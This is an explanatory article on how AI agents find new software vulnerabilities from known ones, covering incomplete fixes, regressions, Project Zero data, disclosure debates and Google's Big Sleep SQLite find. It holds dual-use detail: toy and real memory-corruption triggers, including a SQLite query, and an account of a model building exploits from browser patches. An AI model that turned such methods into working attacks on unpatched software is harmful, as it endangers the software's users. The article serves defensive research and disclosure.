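# Variant analysis by AI: finding new software vulnerabilities from known ones

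## What is variant analysis, and how does it differ from exploiting a known bug or finding one unaided?

Variant analysis is the search for new software vulnerabilities that resemble a known one. The searcher works out what caused the known bug, then looks for other places where the same mistake has gone unnoticed. Security researchers did this by hand long before language models could read code, and AI systems now do it too. It is an awkward test of what those systems can do, because the search starts from a strong hint but, when it succeeds, finds a flaw that nobody knew about.

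### The basic terms

A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker can use to do something the software should not allow, so a bug such as a misplaced button is not a vulnerability. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) require harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability, which means the attacker can read secret information, change something they should not be able to change, or stop the program from working.

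An invented example will carry most of the other terms. Suppose a program in the language C keeps ten numbers in ten slots, which C numbers from 0 to 9. A user sends a slot number, `n`, and a value, and the program stores the value in that slot without looking at `n` first. C does not stop anyone from writing to slot 12 of a ten-slot list. The value simply lands in whatever memory lies next door, and an attacker who picks `n` and the value with care may be able to take over the program that way. The developers learn of this and add a line:

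```
  void save(int n, int value) {
+     if (n < 0 || n > 9) return;
      slots[n] = value;
  }
```

That repair is called a patch. The developers record it in the project's history as a commit, usually with a short message saying what it does. The line-by-line difference it makes (here, the one line with a plus sign) is called the diff. In an open-source project, anyone can read the commit and its diff. The root cause was the missing check on `n`. The input `n = 12` only exposed it, and `n = 500` would have too.

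A proof of concept is an input or program that shows a vulnerability can be triggered, such as an input of `n = 12` that crashes the program. An exploit goes further and uses the vulnerability to achieve something the attacker wants, such as running their own code on the victim's machine.

Publicly disclosed vulnerabilities get an entry in a shared register called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). Each entry has a number that includes a year, such as CVE-2025-53002. Many of the organizations that assign these numbers are software makers.

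"Zero-day" has two senses. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI company Anthropic, uses it for a vulnerability unknown to the software's maintainers. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), Google's yearly count of attacks, uses it more narrowly, for a flaw that somebody maliciously exploited before a patch was public. A bug that a friendly researcher finds and reports is a zero-day only in the first sense. This section uses "zero-day" in the first sense from here on, because that is the one that matters for AI discovery.

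Fuzzing and static analysis are two older techniques for finding bugs. Okun and Fong's *Fuzz Testing for Software Assurance* describes fuzzing as feeding a program invalid, unexpected or random inputs and watching for crashes. A fuzzer aimed at the ten-slot program would probably hit a bad slot number within seconds. Static analysis examines the code without running it. NIST, the US standards agency, recommends it for catching many kinds of vulnerability, and an analyst can also write a custom rule, such as one that flags every place where the program uses an outside number to pick a slot without checking it. An agent is a language model that works in steps with tools such as a code browser, a shell and a debugger. It can read a function, form a guess, test it, and revise the guess if the test fails. It can also run a fuzzer or write a static-analysis rule, so one system often combines all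 three approaches.

### What a variant hunter does

Stone (2022), writing for Google's vulnerability research team, Project Zero, described variant analysis as looking for vulnerabilities similar to a reported one, and gave some ways to do it.

The most obvious approach is to look for the same bug pattern elsewhere. This depends on describing the pattern at the right level of generality. Someone who describes the bug as "a number from the user picks a slot unchecked" can search the whole program for other cases, whereas "`n = 12` crashes `save`" is too specific to search for. This is why Stone treats root cause analysis, working out the underlying mistake, as generally a prerequisite.

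Another way is to audit the affected component more thoroughly. This is a looser activity, because a researcher who rereads all the code around `save` may find a flaw that has little in common with the first one except its location.

Stone also suggests modifying fuzzers to understand why they missed the bug. A fuzzer may have run for years without hitting it because its inputs never reached that part of the code. This is common in large programs. *Squeezing Juicy Variant Bugs Out of Modern Browsers*, by Zheng, Toffalini and colleagues, reports that fuzzing covers 29% of the Chromium browser's code. Once the researcher has found the blind spot and fixed the fuzzer, it may find other bugs there.

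Microsoft's security response team (MSRC, 2018) made variant analysis the next step after root cause analysis so that it could patch all the variants of a bug together. If it published a fix for only one, attackers could exploit the others. The team supplemented manual code review with a tool that turns a program's code into a database that engineers can query for a pattern.

Practitioners treat variant analysis as separate from finding a first bug. The security firm Trail of Bits publishes a set of instructions for AI agents, titled *Variant Analysis*, for cases where someone has already found a vulnerability and wants to find similar ones. The instructions list initial vulnerability discovery under "When NOT to Use" and point to other instructions for it.

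### Four kinds of variant

Variants come about in different ways, and it helps to keep four of them apart. The ten-slot program can illustrate each.

The first is the incomplete fix. The developers patch the bug, but the patch does not cover the whole root cause:

```
if (n > 9) return;       /* the fix */
slots[n] = value;        /* n = -1 still gets through */
```

Slot 12 is now safe, but slot −1 is exposed. Stone describes a similar fix in Apple's iOS, which checked that a size was below a maximum but did not check a minimum. In other cases, developers close one route to the faulty code and leave another open. Stone found this in Windows and Chromium, where patches blocked the path that the proof-of-concept exploit took, and attackers reached the original flaw by a different path. CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, says developers who make this error "patch the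 exploit", meaning that they block one way of attacking the flaw and mistake that for fixing it.

The second kind is the fix later undone. The original patch was fine. Then somebody changed the code again:

```
/* 2021, with the fix */
if (n < 0 || n > 9) return;
slots[n] = value;

/* 2024, after a clean-up */
slots[n] = value;
```

Maybe the developer in 2024 thought the check was redundant, or never knew why it was there. Programmers call the return of a fixed flaw a regression. The developers of WebKit, the engine of Apple's Safari browser, fixed a flaw in 2013 and undid the fix in 2016, and Stone lists the result among the flaws that attackers were using in 2022. Whether a regression is a new vulnerability is debatable, since the root cause and the location can both be the same as before. Stone counts it as a variant, and as with other variants, someone searching the code today has an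 old fix to learn from and a live flaw to find.

The third is the same mistake elsewhere in the program. The developers fixed one function and overlooked its neighbor:

```
void save(int n, int value) {
    if (n < 0 || n > 9) return;
    slots[n] = value;
}
void save_label(int n, char *label) {
    labels[n] = label;       /* no check here */
}
```

In this toy version, a text search for `[n]` would be enough. Real cases are usually harder. Zheng and colleagues examined 32 variants of memory bugs in Chromium and sorted them by how each resembled the earlier bug, with some variants falling into more than one category. Only two were plain copies of a faulty line. Eleven were in sibling functions or classes with similar structures and names, like `save` and `save_label`. About four in ten involved the same underlying function or variable as the earlier bug but had different code around it,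 so a search for the name returned far too many results and a search for the exact code pattern returned too few. Nine reached the same root cause through a different chain of function calls, so the original fix didn't stop them, which makes them similar to the incomplete fixes above.

The fourth kind is the same mistake in another program:

```
/* a seat-booking program, by other developers */
int row = read_number(request);
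seats[row] = passenger;
```

This code shares no text with the original. The program has a different purpose and was written by different people, but they made the same omission. Kang, Son and Heo, who built a tool to detect recurring vulnerabilities, write that these arise because developers either reuse vulnerable code or make similar mistakes when implementing the same logic. The seat-booking program is an example of the second cause.

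A variant can look quite different from the original bug. *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from LLaMA-Factory and ms-swift, two independent programs for training AI models. LLaMA-Factory let a user supply the location of an add-on for a model, then loaded whatever was there with a function called `torch.load`, so a malicious file could run the attacker's code. In ms-swift, the user's input also reaches `torch.load`, but the program first inserts it into a text command and has the operating system run that command, which starts a new process that loads the file. A tool that follows direct function calls from the user's input to the dangerous operation would lose track of the input at the text command. Dong and colleagues' system, a team of agents that started from the LLaMA-Factory report, found the flaw in ms-swift.

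### How close a relative has to be

There is no settled rule for how much two bugs must have in common to count as variants. Zheng and colleagues define a variant as a bug with the same root cause as one that developers have already fixed. Dong and colleagues need a definition that works across programs, so they allow the implementations to differ but require the same kind of entry point for the attacker's data, the same kind of dangerous operation that the data reaches, and the same conditions that let it get there. CSET uses the word much more loosely, for any new instance of a known type of flaw.

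If "variant" meant any new bug of a familiar type, almost every discovery would be one, since types such as missing checks on slot numbers have been known for decades. There would then be no distinction between variant analysis and open-ended discovery. The useful sense, which Dong and colleagues aim at, is narrower than a whole class of weakness and wider than a fingerprint of one project's code. In practice, this means the searcher can point to a particular earlier bug, fix or code change, called the seed, from which the search began.

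CVE numbers don't settle the matter either, because the CVE Program assigns them for bookkeeping and has no separate category for variants. Two flaws that developers can fix independently should get separate numbers, so `save` and `save_label` would normally count as two. If a fix is incomplete, the organization assigning the numbers may issue a new one or keep the old one. Products that are vulnerable because they contain the same code must share one number, while products that repeat a mistake in their own code should each get one. The count of new CVE numbers is therefore a rough guide to how many variants a search has found.

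### Three tasks compared

Variant analysis falls between two related tasks, known-bug exploitation and open-ended discovery. In known-bug (or n-day) exploitation, the attacker builds a working attack on a vulnerability that is already public, hoping to reach machines whose owners have not yet installed the patch. In open-ended discovery, the searcher starts with a program but no known bug, suspect location or type of bug to look for.

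| | Known-bug exploitation | Variant analysis | Open-ended discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the searcher starts with | A disclosed vulnerability, often with the diff that fixes it | A seed (a known bug, fix or code change) and the current code | The current code, or a running copy of the program |
| What the searcher must find | A way to trigger that flaw and turn it into an attack | A different, unfixed flaw related to the seed | Any unfixed flaw |
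| What counts as success | An attack that works on the old version and fails on the patched one | Evidence that the new flaw is real, ideally a proof of concept that works on the current version | The same evidence as for a variant |
| Is the result new to the maintainers? | No | Yes, unless someone has already reported it | Yes, unless someone has already reported it |

Xiao and colleagues recently tested how well an AI model could exploit known bugs. They gave Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's most capable model at the time, 18 recent security patches for Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part of the browser that runs code from web pages. For each patch, the model had the public diff, the name of the affected component, Mozilla's severity rating, and builds of the engine from before and after the fix. It had no internet access, and the researchers had removed the maintainers' test for the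 bug from the diff. The model had to produce a crash and then turn it into an attack. An exploit counted only if it read a random secret from a file that JavaScript code should never be able to reach, and only if it worked on the old build and failed on the new one. Mythos Preview built working exploits for 8 of the 18 patched bugs.

Exploiting a known bug is demanding, and parts of it, such as turning a crash into control of the machine, go beyond what a variant hunter has to do. But the diff shows the exploit writer roughly where the flaw is, and the patched build can be used to check the exploit. For a variant hunter, the diff shows only where the seed bug was, which the developers believe they have fixed. Often there is no other flaw nearby, so a search that finds nothing may still have been a good one. If it finds a crash, there is no patched version of the new flaw to test against,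 so the variant hunter has to show that the crash is real and isn't caused by the old bug.

In practice, the line between variant analysis and open-ended discovery is less sharp than in the table. A searcher with no seed might still get a hint to look in one file, or only for missing checks. Such hints make the search easier without making it variant analysis, and a report that a model found a bug "on its own" does not always mention them.

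The last two columns of the table match on success and novelty but differ in what the searcher had at the start. A variant that the maintainers do not know about is a zero-day, just like an unknown flaw found unaided, so no patch exists and every user is exposed. Dong and colleagues therefore call their finds "zero-day vulnerabilities", though each search began from a published bug. Similarly, SQLite's developers did not know about the flaw that Google's Big Sleep agent found in the database in 2024, though Google Project Zero (2024) had given the agent a recent code change to start from.

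When a model finds a new flaw by working from a known one, two people can agree on every fact and still disagree about what the find proves. One concludes that the model can discover vulnerabilities, because the flaw was real and unknown, while the other sees a model following a lead. The word "variant" can also describe either the flaw or how it was found. Zheng and colleagues used the second sense when they sorted their Chromium reports. They counted a bug as a variant only if someone had found it by working from an earlier one. They did not count a bug that someone had found independently and only later recognized as similar, even though the faulty code could have been exactly the same.

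## How often does a fixed bug leave relatives behind, and who looks for them?

The best-known evidence comes from real attacks. In mid-2019 Google's Project Zero began a program to study zero-days that attackers had used, and its researcher Maddie Stone compared them with bugs that were already public. "Zero-day" here has the narrower sense of a flaw that somebody exploited before a patch was out.

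Stone's *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020* found that 6 of the 24 zero-days detected in 2020 (25%) were closely related to bugs already disclosed. By June 15, 2022, Stone had identified at least 9 variants among the 18 zero-days detected so far that year. Google's *The Ups and Downs of 0-days* (2023) put the total for 2022 at 17 variants out of 41 zero-days (41%). Eight of those 17 were variants of flaws that attackers had used as zero-days in 2020 or 2021, so defenders had already caught and studied a close relative. Charrier and colleagues counted 90 zero-days in 2025 but did not report how many were variants, so the 2022 share may be the most recent available.

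### What counted as related

Stone judged relatedness by hand, comparing the faulty code and the inputs that triggered it. Some of the 2020 pairs are nearly identical. In Internet Explorer's old JavaScript engine, the garbage collector, which frees memory that a script has finished with, failed to track certain variables, so a script could keep using memory that the engine had already freed. Attackers exploited four versions of this mistake between 2018 and early 2020, and Google attributed all four to the same group. One version triggered the bug while sorting a list and another while converting an object to text, but Project Zero's test script was otherwise the same for both. In a Windows printing component, attackers had controlled a memory copy by sending a message of type 0x75, and the next year's attack did the same with type 0x6D.

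Other pairs took more judgment. Apple and Microsoft had each developed their own copy of the same Adobe font code for over 20 years. A researcher reported to Microsoft in 2014 that its copy mishandled negative numbers, and in 2020 attackers exploited a similar mistake in a different operation in Apple's copy. Stone counted this as a variant but was not sure anyone should have expected Apple to pick up the earlier fix. Stone also doubted that attackers had exploited one of the six, a Firefox bug, but kept it because the official advisory said they had.

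The total can vary considerably depending on which bugs are counted. Dark Reading's *Patch Imperfect* (2021), covering a talk by Stone, put the 2020 share at more than a third by including bugs with incomplete patches. Stone's write-up lists three such bugs, but two are already among the six, so the higher figure may count some bugs twice.

A larger problem is that Project Zero could only count attacks that somebody detected and disclosed. Defenders who have just analyzed one exploit know what the next might look like, which probably makes variants easier to catch than wholly new bugs and so raises their share of the count. But an analyst who has never heard of the earlier bug will not recognize the new one as a variant, which lowers the share. Google suggested that the share may have risen since 2020 because defenders got better at recognizing variants, defenders got better at detecting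 attacks that use them, attackers used more variants, or developers fixed bugs less thoroughly. It thought the answer was probably a mix. With numbers this small, the rise from 25% to 41% could also be chance.

### Three fixes that did not hold

The Windows patch that blocked only the known exploit's path was for win32k, a core part of the system, where attackers had exploited the original flaw in 2021. In terms of the ten-slot program, it was as if the developers had put the check in one of the functions that call `save`, and not in `save` itself:

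```
void from_menu(int n, int value) {
    if (n < 0 || n > 9) return;    /* the fix */
    save(n, value);
}
void from_file(int n, int value) {
    save(n, value);                /* still open */
}
```

Attackers came back in 2022 by another route. Stone had already documented the same error in more detail in the Windows printing component. Microsoft's June 2020 patch made attackers send offsets (distances from a starting point) instead of raw memory addresses, but the program still did not check where the copy would land. Stone reported this in September with a working trigger, and Microsoft released a fuller patch in January 2021.

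The iOS fix in IOMobileFrameBuffer, which handles the display, checked for a maximum size but not a minimum. *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?* (Qi, Li and Wang, 2026) describes a very similar mistake in XFS, a Linux file system. The developers added a check that a count read from the disk did not exceed a maximum, but they had declared the count as a signed number, so a very large value could be treated as negative and pass the check. They corrected this 18 days later by declaring the count unsigned.

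The WebKit flaw has a longer history, which Stone (2022) traced through the project's commits. WebKit keeps an object for each entry in the browsing history and counts how many parts of the program are using it, so that it can free the memory when none are. One piece of code used the object without adding to the count. A malicious page could replace the history entry while that code was running, causing WebKit to free the old object while it was still in use.

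Stone says the developers did an excellent job in 2013. They fixed every path to the flaw rather than only the reported one, added a test, and explained the problem in the commit message. Then, in December 2016, a developer tidying up code across 95 files changed one function back to the uncounted kind, reasoning that nothing there needed the count. A clean-up that October had made this look correct. The 2013 test did not catch the change because it reached the flaw by a different path, which other protections from 2013 still blocked. The flaw stayed open for five years, until Apple fixed it in January 2022 as a zero-day that attackers were already exploiting.

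Someone checking the 2013 patch for completeness would have found nothing wrong. To catch a regression like this, maintainers have to check that old fixes are still in place.

### How many fixes are incomplete

A maintainer who has just fixed a bug needs to know how likely it is that a related bug remains. Project Zero's counts don't measure this, because Stone started from flaws that attackers had used and looked backward for earlier related bugs. Measuring it would require starting from fixed bugs and looking for related ones.

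*SoK*, a survey of AI in vulnerability research (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), cites a finding that about 7% of 4,080 security fixes failed to remove the vulnerability fully. The figure comes from *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches* (Li and Paxson, 2017) and is less certain than it looks.

Li and Paxson collected 4,080 commits that fixed 3,094 CVEs in open-source projects. They searched each project's history for later commits that mentioned the same CVE number or the original commit, and found that 22% of the CVEs had more than one commit. Where all the commits came within a day, they assumed that the developers had delivered the fix in pieces. Excluding those cases left 440 CVEs, about 14% of the total. They read a random 50 of these and judged that the first fix had been incomplete in 26, or 52%. Applying that rate to the 14%, they estimated that about 7% of all security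 fixes were incomplete.

The estimate rests on 26 cases, and sampling error alone would allow anything from about 5% to 9%. It is more likely to be too low than too high, because Li and Paxson could not detect a follow-up fix whose author didn't mention the earlier one, and some of the newer patches may have had flaws that nobody had found yet. Among the incomplete fixes in the sample, the median wait for the follow-up was about half a year.

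Qi and colleagues found a lower rate in a much larger dataset. They classed 641 of 25,113 CVEs with open-source patches (2.6%) as having an incomplete first fix. This figure is best read as a minimum, because they relied on the patches listed in the US National Vulnerability Database, whose staff often don't hear about later fixes. Li and Paxson found multiple commits for only 11.5% of their CVEs in that database, but for 22% after they searched the projects' own histories.

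Both studies measured only incomplete fixes, but a relative can survive in other ways. If developers fix `save` and someone finds the same mistake in `save_label` a year later, the second bug will normally get its own CVE number, and neither study would connect the two. The share of fixed bugs with a relative of any kind is therefore unknown, though presumably higher than 7%. Even 7% is enough to keep attackers supplied. It comes to roughly 230 vulnerabilities in Li and Paxson's data, while the attacks that defenders detected in all of 2022 used 17 variants.

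### Follow-up flaws within days

Two recent cases show how quickly related bugs can turn up once a serious one is public. The clearer one concerns React Server Components, the part of the React web toolkit that runs on a website's server. In early December 2025 the React team patched a flaw there that let attackers run their own code on the server. The flaw had the maximum severity score of 10.0, and attackers were soon using it. The Hacker News (2025) reported that researchers then found more flaws while trying to get around the patches.

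According to the project's own notice (React, 2025), a researcher reported a way to make a server reveal its source code on December 3. The next day, another reported a request that sent the server into an endless loop. The team published fixes for both on December 11. That same day, it received a report of another way to hang the server, and its own developers found a case the new fix had missed. More cases followed, which the team patched on January 26, 2026, and users who had installed the December versions had to update again.

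The source-code leak and the first endless loop were new flaws that people found because the first bug led them to examine the same packages. The original patch worked, and neither flaw let an attacker run code. The later server-hanging bugs came from an incomplete fix to the endless loop. The React team said such follow-up discoveries are common after critical vulnerabilities and generally a healthy sign, since researchers were testing whether the fix worked.

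The other case is from the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. On April 29, 2026, the security firm Theori disclosed Copy Fail, a flaw that lets an ordinary user take full control of a machine by tampering with the page cache, the kernel's in-memory copies of files. Theori had found it with an AI tool in about an hour of scanning, according to InfoQ's *Copy Fail and Dirty Frag* (2026). On May 7, the researcher Hyunwoo Kim disclosed Dirty Frag, a pair of flaws in the kernel's networking code with the same effect. Fragnesia followed on May 13. James (2026) passed it on to other maintainers in *Linux kernel LPE ("fragnesia", copyfail 3.0)* as a separate bug in the same area as Dirty Frag, with its own patch.

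The dates make it doubtful that the first disclosure, Copy Fail, led to the second, Dirty Frag. Help Net Security's *Dirty Frag* (2026) reports that Kim had privately told the kernel's maintainers about both Dirty Frag flaws on April 29 and 30, just as Copy Fail became public, so Kim may well have been working on them already. The Hacker News (2026) quotes Kim as placing Dirty Frag in the same class of bug as Copy Fail and a 2022 flaw called Dirty Pipe, but that resemblance doesn't show where the search began. The number of follow-up reports is also not much of a guide to how many related bugs there were. Rice (2026), at the security firm VulnCheck, describes a noisy wave of AI-generated disclosures and recycled proofs of concept after the first two.

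### Who gets there first

A published fix shows both attackers and maintainers what the mistake was and roughly what code containing it looks like. Ian Beer of Project Zero argues that attackers take the easiest route, so as long as developers fix bugs without thorough root cause analysis, it makes sense for attackers to try reviving a known bug before hunting for a new one. The group behind the Internet Explorer attacks could reuse its exploit method because it only had to change how it triggered the bug.

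Attackers can often learn of a bug before it is announced, because open-source developers usually commit the fix in public and disclose the vulnerability later, when they release a new version. Li and Paxson found that developers had committed the fix more than a week before disclosure for over half of the CVEs in their data. Anyone watching the commits had that time to exploit the bug or look for others like it.

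A known bug can also lead defenders to others. In June 2022, Stone previewed the talk about that year's variants for colleagues. It described a bug in the driver for ARM's Mali graphics chip, which many Android phones use. The description prompted another Project Zero researcher, Jann Horn, to audit the driver, and within three weeks Horn had found five more exploitable vulnerabilities. Beer heard from several sources that some of the five were already for sale on the zero-day market. If so, Horn's audit took working attacks away from people who had them.

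ARM fixed all five bugs by August. But when Project Zero later tested its phones with Mali GPUs, every one was still vulnerable because the phone makers had not passed the fixes on. An attacker who finds a variant can use it immediately, while a defender has to get a patch written, released and installed.

Maintainers usually know about a bug first, so while the report is private, they can search for variants and publish all the fixes together, as Microsoft's response team set out to do in 2018. This advantage lasts only until someone else finds the bug. Kim's Dirty Frag report was supposed to stay private until May 12, but an unrelated third party broke the embargo five days early, according to iTnews' *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure*.

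### How much detail to publish

A fix can lead people to related bugs, and a good explanation of the fix can make those bugs easier to find. Shephard (2026) raised this concern on May 11, 2026, in *Public security analysis and LLM-assisted variant discovery*, posted to oss-security, a public mailing list where open-source maintainers discuss vulnerabilities. Shephard reported finding real vulnerabilities by using language models to go through public bug records, code reviews, commit messages and advisories. Such material, Shephard wrote, was increasingly useful for finding variants and regressions, even after developers had fixed the bug under discussion. Shephard suggested still publishing what a bug does and how to fix it, but considering restricted channels for deeper analysis, such as reasoning about nearby sensitive code.

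The list's archive shows no replies to that message. Subscribers were discussing a related question, whether to keep reports of AI-found bugs private at all. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Stanley (2026), a vulnerability coordinator for the large cloud-computing project OpenStack, argued that the volume of reports was causing accidental leaks and that working in public would let more people help. Colleagues had countered that searching with public AI services is slow and expensive, so it is wrong to assume that anyone else could easily find the same bug. Stanley decided for the time being to avoid embargoes unless they were necessary.

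Bachmeyer (2026) went further in the same thread, arguing that maintainers should assume attackers already know about any bug found with a public AI model, and should fix it in the open as fast as they can. The best evidence for this came from Clemens Lang, who works on cryptography for Red Hat's Linux. He had seen several independent groups using AI report the same bug while it was still under embargo. A poster from Shephard's company, ROI AI, replied that publishing reports puts maintainers under time pressure and helps attackers, and that there was little sign of duplicates.

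Shephard had also posted to this thread on May 11. He argued that AI had made old insecure patterns in large projects much easier to find, and that maintainers should use the same models to remove these patterns before attackers found them. Klyver (2026) replied that AI users were already swamping projects with bogus reports and fixes, and that anyone who finds a bug with a model must first confirm that it is real.

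Shephard and Bachmeyer both believe that AI makes it easy to find what someone else has found, but they draw opposite conclusions about secrecy. So far the public record does not show attackers speeding up. Lbath and colleagues found that disclosures more than doubled in 2026, while the time from disclosure to attack did not change noticeably. However, they measured attacks on the disclosed bugs, and Shephard was concerned about related bugs.

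Secrecy would also make defenders' work harder. Google advised in 2023 sharing as many technical details as possible, and the WebKit case supports that advice. Stone could work out what had happened because the developers had described the bug in their 2013 commit message, though an attacker could have read the same message. An open-source project can keep its reasoning private but cannot hide the diff, and Shephard did not say how many of the new finds depended on written analysis and how many a model could have made from the diff alone.

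## What did Google's Naptime and Big Sleep do, and why was the SQLite find called variant analysis?

In autumn 2024, Google gave its Big Sleep agent a number of recent changes to the SQLite database engine, each with its commit message and diff, and asked it to find related bugs that nobody had fixed. The agent found one that an attacker could probably have exploited. Project Zero believed this was the first public example of an AI agent finding an unknown, exploitable memory bug in widely used software. The model behind Big Sleep's find is now long out of date, but the case still bears on how much a model can get from a diff. Google described the work as variant analysis, though that description fits only in part.

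### Naptime's tools

Big Sleep grew out of Naptime, a system Project Zero had been building since mid-2023. In June 2024, Glazunov and Brand (2024) described Naptime as having "a particular focus on automating variant analysis". Naptime's name was a joke about the naps they could take while it did their jobs.

Naptime gave a language model four tools, meant to let it work roughly as a human bug hunter does:

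- The code browser showed the model the source of any function or variable it asked for, and every place where the program used it. The model could follow one thread through a large program without reading the rest.
- A Python tool ran short scripts, for exact arithmetic and for building inputs too fiddly to write out by hand.
- The debugger ran the target program on an input, paused it at points the model chose, and showed what values it held there.
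- With the reporter, the model could announce that it had succeeded or that it was giving up.

When the model announced success, another part of the system automatically checked whether it had met the success condition, which was usually that the program crashed. To make crashes easier to detect, Glazunov and Brand compiled each program with AddressSanitizer, a tool that stops a program when it touches memory it should not. Without it, a write to slot 12 of the ten-slot program might land somewhere harmless and go unnoticed.

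Google's researchers had hoped that a model could weigh several theories about a bug within one long run, but this was highly inefficient. They instead started many separate runs, so that the model could follow a different theory in each. The automatic check made this practical, since nobody had to read 20 confidently worded reports to find the correct one.

### The benchmark scores

Glazunov and Brand tested Naptime on two parts of CyberSecEval 2, a Meta benchmark of small artificial programs. In the "buffer overflow" tests, the model had to make a program print a score it could never print in normal use. In the "advanced memory corruption" tests, the model had to crash the program. Meta's researchers had found that no model did very well, and concluded that models at the time were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack or defense.

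Glazunov and Brand thought the test was unrealistically hard. A model received the whole source file and had to reply with only the input that solved the test. It could not reason in writing or run the program.

One of their examples shows the problem this caused. The program reads a four-byte number, then a four-byte length, then text of that length. It copies the text into a 32-byte space without checking that it fits. Under the original rules, GPT-4 answered with four Bs and a long row of As. There were enough As to overflow the space, but the program never copied them. It read the first four As as the length, about 1.09 billion, found far less text than that, and rejected the input. The program prints every number it reads, so a model that could run it once would have had a good chance of spotting the mistake.

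With Naptime, the top score rose from 0.05 to 1.00 on buffer overflows and from 0.24 to 0.76 on memory corruption. These headline figures compare a single attempt under Meta's rules with up to 20 attempts under Naptime's. The results for GPT-4 Turbo allow a fairer comparison:

| GPT-4 Turbo's score | Original prompt, 1 attempt | Original prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
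|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Memory corruption, with AddressSanitizer | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| Memory corruption, with a shortcut removed | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.55 |

On buffer overflows, the tools helped a lot even in a single attempt, but on memory corruption they added little until the model also had many attempts. The last row is there because Glazunov and Brand noticed that some of the programs were too easy to crash. A helper function halted the program on any unexpected character, so one wrong character counted as a crash. When they removed that check and reran the tests, the best score for any model with 20 attempts fell from 0.76 to 0.58.

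Small changes to the setup raised scores substantially. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a smaller Google model, scored only 0.26 on buffer overflows with 20 attempts when the prompt didn't mention that the task involved a vulnerability. When Glazunov and Brand added a sentence saying so, the score rose to as much as 0.72. On the original memory-corruption tests, extending each run from 16 steps to 32 raised the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro's score from 0.60 to 0.76.

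Glazunov and Brand cautioned that such scores came from test programs that all contained a bug, which the model always reached by supplying an input. Much of real security research is finding the right place to look and working out what an attacker can control. They compared solving isolated challenges to running a targeted fuzzer during a manual review, which is far from working as an autonomous researcher. They also thought the tools needed substantial progress before they would make a difference to security researchers' daily work.

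The benchmark did not provide seeds either. Models received a program with a bug somewhere in it but no earlier bug to learn from, so the scores did not measure variant analysis, Naptime's main intended use.

### The SQLite experiment

Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, joined the project, which became Big Sleep. The team had been measuring its progress on small programs with known vulnerabilities. It chose SQLite for its first extensive test on real software because Team Atlanta, an entrant in a contest run by DARPA, the US defense research agency, had just used AI to find a bug there. That bug was a null-pointer dereference, in which a program tries to use an empty memory address. Project Zero wanted to see whether its agent could find something more serious.

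The team gave two reasons for choosing variant analysis. First, attackers kept exploiting variants of bugs that developers had already patched, so evidently fuzzing was missing these variants and finding them by hand was worth an attacker's time. Second, the team thought the task suited the language models of 2024 better than open-ended research did. The details of a fixed vulnerability remove much of the ambiguity, because the search can start from a definite theory that there is probably a similar bug somewhere.

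The team collected recent commits to SQLite and removed by hand those that were trivial or changed only the documentation. It put a commit's message and diff into the prompt of the agent, which used Gemini 1.5 Pro, and told the agent to review the current code for related issues that might still be unfixed. The agent could run a copy of SQLite's command-line program, which the team had built with the developers' internal checks switched on.

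### A column number below zero

The bug was in the code for `generate_series`, a virtual table that produces lists of numbers. A virtual table can be queried like any other table, but code produces its rows on demand. For example, `generate_series(1,10,1)` gives the numbers from 1 to 10 in steps of 1. The table's four columns are value (number 0), start (1), stop (2) and step (3). When a query sets a condition on one of them, such as `start = 1`, SQLite passes the column's number to the function `seriesBestIndex`, which helps plan how to run the query.

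A query can also set a condition on the rowid, a row number that SQLite handles separately from the ordinary columns. SQLite marks such a condition with the special column number −1. Every function that receives column numbers therefore has to watch for −1, and `seriesBestIndex` did not handle it correctly. Simplified, the lines that matter were:

```
int aIdx[7];                       /* seven slots, 0 to 6 */

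iCol = column - 1;                 /* rowid: -1 - 1 = -2 */
assert(iCol >= 0 && iCol <= 2);    /* test builds only */
aIdx[iCol] = i;                    /* writes to slot -2 */
```

The function subtracts 1 to count from the start column, which makes start 0, stop 1 and step 2. For the rowid, the subtraction gives −2, so the program writes to slot −2 of a list whose slots begin at 0. This is the same kind of stray write as the one to slot −1 in the ten-slot program.

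Each slot is four bytes, so the write lands eight bytes below the list. In the build that the team examined, the function stored a pointer there, the memory address of the condition it was working on. The write replaced half of the pointer, and the function would use the damaged address on its next pass through the loop. The exact effect varies with the compiler and its settings, but Project Zero judged the flaw likely to be exploitable.

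Developers write `assert` lines to catch their own mistakes. The line halts a test build if the condition in brackets is false, and it is left out of release builds. SQLite's developers had already written down the exact condition that the bug violated. A test that used a rowid condition on this table would have triggered the check, but apparently nobody had run one.

### From the seed to the crash

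The seed for the successful run was commit 1976c3f7, which Project Zero described as fairly large and non-obvious. It changed how SQLite handles conditions shared by several branches of an "or" query on a virtual table. The agent inferred that the old code had mixed up the numbers it used to refer to those conditions. It guessed that any related vulnerability would be in two query planner functions that deal with conditions on virtual tables, and it began by reading one of them.

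After exploring the code for several steps, the agent modified the test that came with the commit and ran it. The program exited with an error because the test relied on an extension called TCL, which the team's copy of SQLite did not include. The agent worked out that it needed a different virtual table, searched the source code for built-in ones, and picked `generate_series` from several.

Big Sleep was still targeting the planner, with only a vague hypothesis about triggering "incorrect constraint handling" there. But when the planner processes a query on `generate_series`, it calls `seriesBestIndex`, where the program crashed.

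So the agent found this bug while looking for a different one. The missing extension may even have helped, since with TCL available the agent could have kept testing the table from the commit. But the team often saw the model go straight to `generate_series` when writing tests. They attributed this to the model's existing knowledge of SQLite, which seemed to be much greater than their own and cannot have come from the diff.

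Once it had a crash to explain, the agent did much better. It traced the failure to the column number −1 and wrote a query to trigger that case on purpose:

```
SELECT * FROM generate_series(1,10,1) WHERE ROWID = 1;
```

The agent listed the stop and step columns in the wrong order, but this made no difference. Its final summary explained why the check had failed and how −1 became −2, and Project Zero considered it almost ready to send to SQLite's developers. The team's own tests showed what the same query would do to memory in a release build, and that effect made the bug a serious vulnerability.

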